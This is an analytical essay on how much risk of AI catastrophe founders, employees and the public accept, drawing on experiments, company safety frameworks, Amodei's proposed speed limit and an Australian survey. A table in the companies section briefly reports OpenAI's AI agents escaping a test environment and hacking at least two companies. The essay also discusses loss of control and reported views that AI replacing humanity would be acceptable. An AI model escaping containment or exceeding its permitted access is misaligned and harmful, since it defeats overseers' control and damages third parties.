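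Musk was speaking at a product launch and probably meant nothing so definite. His wish matters more for timing, because he was 54 when he made the remark and a 30-year pause would probably mean missing it. Even if AI never lengthens anyone's life, someone with this wish has a reason to oppose a long delay that members of the public without such curiosity lack.

### If AI succeeded us

*The control key* (2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography that also appeared in TIME, gives a fuller account of Larry Page's reported indifference to human extinction. At Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley, Musk warned that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people. He saw no reason why a machine's consciousness, if it could have one, would be less valuable than ours, and he accused Musk of being a "specist", someone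 biased towards his own species.

Accounts of the quarrel differ. An article quoted by SSC Podcast (2024) places it at Musk's birthday in 2015. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* reports that Page expected people and intelligent machines to merge, after which different kinds of intelligence would compete. This is milder than replacement and need not involve anyone's death. Isaacson wrote with Musk's cooperation, and Musk has often told the story, so Page's position may have become cruder in the retelling.

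Other people have defended similar views under their own names. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has argued in talks that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. Some supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, have said they would not mind if AI replaced humans.

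The formula with uC shows how much this changes the risk that someone who cares about the future beyond his own life should accept. If successful AI would double the value of that future, and extinction counts as zero, he should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. If he also thinks there is a 25 percent chance that an AI that wiped us out would be conscious and would build a future as good as the one he hopes for, his limit rises to 67 percent. If he puts that chance at 50 percent, he should go ahead at any risk, because by his reckoning even certain extinction would be no worse than never building AI.

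Page's reported argument was about conscious machines, so an AI that killed everyone and had no conscious experience would be a total loss on his view too. A founder who welcomes AI successors therefore still has to estimate how likely a runaway AI is to be a worthy one, which is at least as hard as estimating p(doom).

Better forecasts of danger would not make such a founder agree with the nurse. She could accept all his estimates and still refuse, because she wants her children to live and does not see an admirable machine as a replacement for them. Their values differ, so their risk tolerance really does differ too. Nobody has measured how common the founder's view is inside the frontier companies. Page no longer runs Google but remains one of its controlling shareholders.

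Musk rejected Page's view and came to think that the man who controlled the leading AI lab did not care whether humanity survived. That made a victory by Google look worse to him and a rival lab look more necessary. In 2015 he helped recruit Sutskever from Google to OpenAI. According to Fortune, this is what really ended his friendship with Page.

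## Experiments on taking risks for oneself and for others

Hinton, Musk and Page may be unusual people, and we can't tell from their statements whether others in their position would take the same risks. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same choice and change one thing at a time, such as who bears the loss. If people take more risk when others share the loss, or if founders take more risk than other people, AI developers might accept more risk than the public would, even if they didn't stand to gain more personally. No published experiment seems to have tested the people who build frontier AI, so the evidence comes from ordinary volunteers, professionals and the owners of much smaller firms.

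### Choosing for somebody else

Most of these experiments compare what people choose for themselves with what they choose for someone who has no say. The person deciding, unlike a founder, usually gains nothing from the risk, so the experiments show how people treat a risk to others when their own interests don't interfere.

Pavel Atanasov pooled 28 results from 18 studies with 4,784 participants and found that people were slightly more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. At 0.15, a random choice for someone else would be more cautious than a random choice for oneself about 54 percent of the time. The difference grew to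 0.33 when a choice could bring a loss, and disappeared when people could only gain.

A larger analysis, *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants. It found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but the results varied with the kind of decision.

| Kind of decision | Results pooled | Risk taken for others, compared with oneself |
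|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | No difference (0.01) |
| Money | 54 | No difference (0.01) |
| Friendship and romance | 9 | More risk (0.55) |
| Medical treatment | 15 | Less risk (−0.27) |
| Any decision with only losses at stake | 12 | Less risk (−0.26) |

The medical row is the closest to a decision about survival, and it suggests that people are more cautious for others than for themselves. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that people chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves when physical safety was at stake. One explanation is that people choose for others what society approves of, which is boldness in romance and caution about health. If that is right, how cautious AI developers are on other people's behalf would depend on what their colleagues admire, and people at an AI company may admire boldness more than people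 at a hospital do.

Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found an average shift of only 0.10 towards more risk for others. But according to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025), people were more cautious for others by 0.66 to 0.78 in hypothetical scenarios with high stakes. To test whether people who make decisions for others at work show the same caution, Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian financial advisers, local government and hospital leaders, and other employees. Each person considered a problem such as a pension investment or a round of layoffs, and chose between a certain benefit and a gamble on a larger one that might yield nothing. Some decided for themselves and others for a client or colleague.

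The experiments were large enough to detect a difference about half the size of those found earlier, but Mayiwar found no consistent difference. Professionals treated other people's risks much like their own. Managers showed no sign of being careless with others, which is mildly reassuring, but they also showed no sign of the extra care that a decision about everybody's life might seem to call for. The scenarios were hypothetical, and each involved one other person or a workplace, not a population.

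Experiments with real payouts have produced conflicting results on whether people take less risk for others than for themselves. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2020), in *Risk taking on behalf of others*, found that fewer people took a high risk with others' money than with their own, and that people picked safer job offers for others. In a hypothetical lottery, the difference disappeared. *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences* lists Bolton and Ockenfels (2010) among the studies that found more caution for others, but its own participants made the same choices for others as for themselves.

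Other experiments point towards people taking more risk for others than for themselves. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) paid a random sample of Danes according to their choices. When nobody could lose money, the participants chose the same for others as for themselves. When losses were possible, they took more risk for others. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a loss frightens people less when it is somebody else's. Atanasov's pooled results point the other way on losses. Batteux and colleagues pooled 18 money results in which people could either gain or lose, and found no difference between choices for oneself and for others, so neither pattern is safe to rely on.

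In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, people who disliked risk took more of it for a stranger than for themselves, and people who liked risk took less. Both groups chose for a friend as they would for themselves. If this held for AI, a founder who liked risking his own life would be somewhat more careful with strangers' lives.

How cautious people are on others' behalf may also depend on how they learn about a danger. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people who learned the odds from the results of repeated choices became more cautious when choosing for others. Giving them a description of the odds removed the effect. AI developers have only descriptions of the odds of extinction, such as a colleague's p(doom).

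### When the person deciding stands to gain

The experiment closest to a founder's position gave people a financial reason to take risks for others. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) let a large random sample of people take risks on behalf of others and varied how they were paid. Some had hedged pay, which was protected against the risks they took, and others competed in a tournament that rewarded the best result. Both groups exposed others to much more risk than people without such incentives did, though altruistic people did this less.

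The published version, *Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020), concludes that people respond to these incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", and adds that they hardly need to be "financial psychopaths" to do so. This is the best experimental support for the idea that ordinary people in a builder's position would take risks that the people affected might refuse.

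The hedged pay resembles AI development only for disasters that the developer would survive. An executive whose model helps criminals shut down a hospital network may keep his fortune while patients suffer. The tournament is a better match for extinction, because developers could not protect themselves from it.

Accountability might restrain people who take risks on behalf of others. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own unless they had to answer for their decisions. They also cite evidence that doctors choose more cautiously for patients than for themselves because they fear being sued. An AI executive could expect to be held accountable for a failed product or a data leak, but not for human extinction.

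The small stakes weaken all of this evidence. In the money experiments that Batteux and colleagues reviewed, all but one study used sums of two or three digits, and the real payments were often worth less than ten pounds or dollars. Someone who cares little about losing a stranger's €5 might behave very differently when a stranger's life is at risk, as the more cautious medical choices suggest. But those choices were hypothetical, and people who imagine deciding about a friend's treatment may report what they would like to think they would do, rather than what they would actually do.

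### Whether founders are bolder

Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs mind risk less than other people, but offered no evidence. Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag tested this on 910 Dutch entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 other employees in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (2016). The managers are the more useful comparison because they resembled the entrepreneurs in age, education and income and also ran organisations, but usually didn't own them.

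Participants rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. They also made choices that could earn them real money. One list measured risk aversion in the economist's sense, with ten choices between a coin flip for €300 and a certain payment that rose from €25 to €250 down the list. Another measured loss aversion, which is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. In that list, participants could accept or refuse coin flips that would win them €6 or lose them between €1 and €10.

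Koudstaal and colleagues repeated the study a year later with 1,931 people, most of them new. This time the coin flip in the loss test could win €300 or lose up to €350. Some participants also named a price for buying a fancy bread tray, while others, who already had one, named a price for selling it. Owners who dislike losses ask for much more than buyers offer.

| Measure | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
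|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated dislike of risk (0–10) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Safe choices out of ten, only gains possible | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Safe choices out of ten, losses possible | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| How many times more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases (median, later experiment) | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| Price for giving up the tray, as a multiple of the price for buying it | 1.65 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

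Entrepreneurs described themselves as much bolder than managers, but the two groups chose almost alike when only gains were possible. Entrepreneurs differed from managers in being less averse to losses, in both experiments. Employees were more cautious than either group. Entrepreneurs and employees differed by about 0.6 standard deviations in how they described themselves, 0.3 in the gains test and 0.2 in the first loss test. How much founders say they like risk is therefore a poor guide to the risks they would take.

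The difference in loss aversion is small. If a person can win or lose the same amount, and accepts the bet whenever the possible gain outweighs the pain of the possible loss, the medians in the table imply that a typical entrepreneur would accept up to a 37 percent chance of losing, and a typical manager or employee up to about 35 percent. A difference of two percentage points could not explain why one group would accept a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and another would refuse 1 percent.

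The gains test also gives a rough estimate of curvature, which strongly affects the results of the economic models. Entrepreneurs' and managers' choices imply a value between 0 and 0.21, and employees' between 0.21 and 0.37. All are far below the values of 1 to 2 in Jones's tables. It would be a mistake to put them into his formulas, where they would justify almost any risk for a large enough fortune. The calculation treats the €300 as all the money a person had, and people's choices over small sums are a bad guide to how they would treat their whole wealth, let alone their lives. The comparison between groups is more informative than the values, and it supports Jones's guess only weakly.

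Most of these entrepreneurs ran far smaller companies than Altman or Amodei. Forty-three percent had at most one employee, and only about 1 percent had more than 500. They also had a modest financial incentive to think hard about their choices, because the organisers paid only 21 of the entrepreneurs and managers, about 1 in 62, and no more than €675 each. The experiments cannot show whether bold people start companies or whether running one makes people bolder. Owners of incorporated firms, who probably resemble technology founders more than self-employed tradespeople do, were less averse to risk than managers even when only gains were possible, so a test of people who had built large companies might find a wider gap between founders and managers.

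The averages also don't show how many people are at the extremes. If loss aversion followed a bell curve in both groups, with entrepreneurs 0.2 standard deviations lower, an exceptionally low aversion found in one in a thousand employees would be found in about two in a thousand entrepreneurs. Someone who sets out to build superintelligence could easily be one of these people. In Polborn's model of competing developers, the least restrained one determines the danger for everybody, so a single exceptionally bold founder could matter more than the habits of all the others.

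### Boldness in a race

Competition may change behaviour more than temperament does. Koudstaal and colleagues describe an experiment by Holm and others with the heads of 700 private firms in China and 200 members of the local public. The entrepreneurs were no keener on lotteries than the public, but they were more willing to take risks that depended on other people's actions, such as trusting a partner or entering a contest. The risks of an AI race also depend on what others do.

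*Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* reports a laboratory experiment in which people saw how much a peer had earned before they made a risky choice. The more the peer had earned, the less cautious they were. A founder worth $20 billion might likewise feel poor next to a richer one and take more risk, even though the extra money would hardly change his own consumption.

The closest thing to a test with AI is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing each other in pairs. In each round they chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner took a prize of 100 units. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied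 would lose everything, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent for someone who always chose Unsafe.

Each player can gain by choosing Unsafe while the other plays Safe. If both choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. If one chooses Unsafe once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the first player wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that single choice carries only a 10 percent risk, and the player's expected payoff is 99 units.

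Before the race, the participants took a standard test of their willingness to take risks. The data did not support the experimenters' predictions that this willingness would affect how often people chose Unsafe, or that people would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60. The opponent's last move predicted participants' choices better. When the players were level and the participant's own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If real developers behave this way, measuring their personal willingness to take risks might reveal little about what their companies will do.

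The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player was less likely to switch to Unsafe the further ahead they were. But this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in an analysis that ignored opening moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The experimenters also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

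A reckless player in this race risked only his own winnings. A player who stayed Safe and lost faced no risk of a setback, whereas an AI company that held back would still face the danger from its rival. Real developers could therefore be more reckless than the participants, because caution would protect them less, or more careful, because their own gamble would also endanger everybody else.

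## What the companies have done about the risks they describe

Players in the race experiment tended to copy their opponent's last move. Anthropic's safety policy similarly ties some of its promises to what its rivals do. No AI company publishes a risk tolerance, so policies like this one are the nearest substitute. How companies act when a promise becomes expensive is better evidence of how much risk they accept.

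### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards before training or release. Anthropic issued its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk "below acceptable levels", but it gave no number for an acceptable level.

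Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

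Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors' progress and precautions. They apply to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will hold back until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If competitors are close and one of them is careless, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider it.

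A close race is the most likely case. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, less than nine months after it dropped the unconditional promise that might have forced it to stop at that point.

The policy is precise about capability but gives no number for risk. For example, if AI normally advances ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means advancing 81-fold. For risk, Anthropic instead promises a report every three to six months explaining whether, and why, the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Weighing risks against benefits, as the founder's break-even formula also does, sets no maximum risk, whereas an "acceptable level" does, even if that level is unstated.

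Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one other officer approve each report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals would pose regardless of what Anthropic does, the board and the company's independent trust must also approve the report. This is a sensible check because the trust's members, unlike Amodei, have no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. At "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too. OpenAI reserved the right to relax these requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model needs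 tighter security and a review before release. Google DeepMind warned that one company's security measures do much less good if others don't adopt them. None of the three companies named a maximum probability of catastrophe in these documents.

### What the companies have held back

Anthropic and OpenAI have both postponed models or limited access to them for safety reasons.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason |
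|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Public release of its Mythos model | It was too good at finding software vulnerabilities |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its own models | Its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic | Full internal use of one new model, and general release of others | Voluntary caution |
| November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | More time for security and alignment |

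OpenAI stopped after an accident that Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence of caution because no incident forced it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security work, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

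Keeping a model from the public mainly prevents misuse. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company can still use the model internally to build a stronger one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Limits on internal use therefore matter more for loss of control, the danger that frightens Anthropic's own researchers.

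### What the employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at companies that build frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers, and Amodei among the signatories. By early August, 1,324 people had signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

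The letter's signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown; the tools were for use if one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026).

Signing carried little risk for an employee, since chief executives were on the same side. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes the company's endorsement, which placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". The letter is therefore weak evidence that employees are more cautious than their bosses, but it shows that many of them think competition is pushing development faster than is safe.

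### Amodei's speed limit

Until September, Amodei treated a slowdown as a matter for the future. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a broader power to regulate the pace of AI development.

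Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The government could also block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

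As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter delay on its own and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Amodei also defended the length of the pretraining delay, writing that six weeks is "very substantial" when companies are so close together (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Forecasters think these steps gain little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model by the AI Futures Project, where he works, and found that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait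 delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two".

The value of the extra time depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, Amodei's figure, and falls by a fixed fraction each year, as in Bostrom's timing model.

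| Step | Extra time | Risk left if research cuts it by 10% a year | Risk left if research halves it each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 24.98% | 24.9% |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 24.1% | 19.7% |
| The most Amodei hoped for | 2 years | 20.3% | 6.3% |

Anthropic's own steps therefore remove at most about two percentage points from a 25 percent risk, and less if rivals carry on as before. These figures are rough because the model's delays are uncertain and Amodei's 25 percent covers more than loss of control. They also leave out what Anthropic might learn from the security work.

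Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticized Bostrom's timing paper, made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If the point of no return is six model generations away, and progress stops during a 14-day wait for each, humanity gains 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should slow down regardless of what its rivals do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

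### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to loosen those limits as safeguards improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before each step up in capability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Like Anthropic's thresholds, the proposal would limit capability without stating how much risk is tolerable.

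The most quoted line from OpenAI's call for shared limits on superintelligence is that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that OpenAI called this a commitment every frontier company should be willing to make.

The line ranks a future without superintelligence above one in which people lose control. Nearly everyone in this debate would agree, apart from those who welcome AI successors. The founder's formula assumes the same ranking but can still justify a 43 percent risk. Altman and Brockman did not say what chance of losing control would make them give up on superintelligence, so the line does not reveal their risk tolerance. They also worried that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were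 far beyond human understanding.

In the same statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Whether rivals explain the risk

Leaders who accept the danger only because someone else would go ahead should ask for rules that bind themselves as well as others, and should offer more restraint when rivals can be held to it than when acting alone. Much of the record fits this. Amodei asks for a power to block Anthropic's own training runs, and the 60 to 90 days he proposes for everybody is at least four times the 14 days he imposes on his company alone. Anthropic's policy follows the same pattern.

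Such leaders should also welcome a worldwide halt if it were enforceable. Scher and colleagues have drafted a proposal for one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Amodei and Hassabis suggested at Davos that they would pause if everybody did, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing both "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that AI will bring great benefits, that safe AI is possible, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Only the last would no longer apply if the halt covered those states. He added that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was not possible.

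Competition therefore better explains why Amodei accepts the pace of development than why he chose to build AI. He seems willing to run some risk for AI's benefits even without a race. He rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how small they would need to be. OpenAI's statement is even harder to explain as the result of an unwanted race, because Altman and Brockman praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

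The cynical explanation is that companies make these calls to look responsible without giving up much. If so, leaders would call for slowdowns they don't have to carry out, at moments that suit them, and drop promises that begin to hurt. The February rewrite and the employees' letter both fit this. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, days after confidentially filing to go public. Asking for legislation also commits companies to little while nobody expects Congress to pass it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, although he thinks a leader can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices.

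The pretraining delay is the strongest evidence that Anthropic is not purely cynical. Amodei's essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to raise the price at which the company sold them. But the delay seems to have cost shareholders little. The shares were up about 8 percent that morning, and if the forecasters are right, rivals gained only a few days on dangerous capabilities. A delay long enough for OpenAI to take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test.

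### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Testing and inside evaluators cost about the same for a large developer as for a small one, so they are a smaller burden for Anthropic than for a newcomer.

Amodei had answered this charge in August, saying that Anthropic has supported policies that slow frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). His waiting period would probably hurt the leaders most, since they gain most from using their newest model to develop the next. He also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness, which would be an odd position for the head of a company seeking protection. On the other side,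 Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei said the company had never sought to ban them, but he called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of cheaper models on a stronger model's answers. Such a crackdown would help protect Anthropic's lead whether or not it improved safety.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence than an essay because it shows what the company wants written into law. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The November essay is stricter than the draft on each of the points below.

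| | Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models | Evaluators without a licence | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| When the government may block a model | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the risk is unacceptable, through an administrative process |
| State laws | The bill would override some | Most stay, and states may go further |

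Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It had already argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that any override should be "surgical". The criticism may have changed the company's position, or Amodei may be bolder in an essay than Anthropic's lobbyists are with congressional staff. The next draft that Anthropic supports should show which explanation is right. If that draft contains the licensing and the power to block training, the company will have asked for rules that could stop it.

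### The lawsuit that quotes the leaders

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to the insurance news site Claims Journal.

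The case makes frank warnings riskier for the people who give them. Before it, critics could say that a chief executive who talked about extinction was advertising. Now anyone who gives a 25 percent estimate also gives evidence to people who want to shut down his research. If leaders keep giving such numbers, that will be some evidence that they are sincere. If they stop, they may never have believed the numbers, or their lawyers may have told them to stop.

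The companies will presumably fight the suit whatever their motives. A California court cannot stop developers in China, so even a leader who wants a universal halt could object to one that covers only five American companies. How the companies defend themselves should reveal more than whether they fight. Their lawyers might dismiss the warnings as speculation, which would embarrass the people who gave them. Or they might argue that the risk is real but worth taking, and a judge could then ask how large it is and what makes it worthwhile.

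## Surveys of how much AI risk the public would accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence 2025, run by Australian researchers, seems to be the only survey that has offered the public, who had no part in developers' choice to take the risk, a stated chance of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit. Other pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast, whether it worries people and whom they trust with it. Their results show which way opinion leans, but they don't give a level of acceptable risk to compare with an executive's p(doom).

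### A 1 percent risk for 20 more years of life

The researchers surveyed 933 Australians and compiled a technical report in November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Noetel (2026), a psychologist at the university who worked on the survey, describes the main results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*.

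| What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| AI that is at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect it |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent | 80% would support it |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority would support it |
| Accepting a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse |

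Noetel's article paraphrases the questions, but their exact wording matters, mainly because it affects what respondents took "catastrophe" to mean. A 1 percent chance of extinction is much worse than a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills a million people.

The sample also limits the precision of the results. For the survey's first round in early 2024, the team recruited 1,141 adults from an online panel, set quotas for age, gender and state, and adjusted the answers to match the census. People who join such panels may differ from everyone else in ways that quotas can't correct. Even a random sample of 933 would have a margin of error of about three points, so "half" could be a narrow majority or a narrow minority.

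The other half did not refuse the 1 percent risk, though some of them may have been unsure rather than willing. The median respondent's limit for this particular bargain would be about 1 percent. Anyone who refuses a 1 percent risk should also refuse a 10 percent risk for the same benefit, so presumably at least half of the respondents would turn down the low end of Amodei's 10 to 25 percent range. Noetel reports no result for any risk between 1 and 10 percent, so the majority against 10 percent could be narrow or overwhelming.

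But Amodei hopes for a larger benefit, including a lifespan of about 150 years. The survey can't show how many of the people who refused would change their minds for that.

The refusers are much stricter than self-interest would suggest. Under Bostrom's formula, 20 more years of life alone would justify a risk of up to 33 percent, or about half that for someone who discounts future years at 3 percent. The refusers may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, in which case better evidence could persuade them. They may have been thinking of their children, or felt that nobody has the right to make such a bet for everyone, an objection that better evidence about AI's benefits would not overcome.

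Häggström predicted that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question was mad. The survey of Australians partly supports him. Half of the respondents refused the same risk when offered a much smaller gain, but about half did not refuse it.

The answers about delay are more one-sided. Four in five Australians would wait ten years to cut the risk from 5 to 0.5 percent, and most would even wait 50 years, when a respondent who is now 40 would be 90 if still alive. Cutting the risk that much in ten years means cutting it by about a fifth each year. At that rate, Bostrom's simplest timing rule is to launch superintelligence once the risk has fallen to about 10 percent, so he would launch immediately at 5 percent. People who accept a 50-year delay must either care a good deal about later generations or expect little from AI that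 they would miss. They may also not have thought about what they would miss, because the question, as Noetel describes it, includes what a delay would prevent but not what people would lose by waiting. Amodei, who does consider that loss, hoped for a delay of a year or two.

### Testing the claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying

Noetel bases his headline number on the aviation result. He writes that commercial flying kills about 150 people a year, or one passenger in 30 million per flight. For AI, he relies on forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 between 2 and 12 percent. He concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Using AI experts' estimates instead, he gets 30,000 times.

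He omits the intermediate steps, but his figures imply most of them. Four thousand times 150 deaths is 600,000 deaths a year, which matches five aircraft a day with about 330 people on each. Over the 74 years to 2100, that is 44 million deaths. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent, a catastrophe must kill about 2.2 billion people on average, or a little over a quarter of everyone alive. That is roughly the average if one catastrophe in five killed everyone and the rest each killed a tenth of humanity.

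The multiple depends heavily on that assumption.

| People killed in an AI catastrophe | Average deaths a year at a 2% risk by 2100 | Compared with aviation |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity | 220,000 | 1,500 times |
| A little over a quarter (implied by Noetel's figures) | 600,000 | 4,000 times |
| Everyone | 2.2 million | 15,000 times |

If 600,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, an individual's yearly risk is about 1 in 14,000. A passenger would have to take about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day, to run the same risk.

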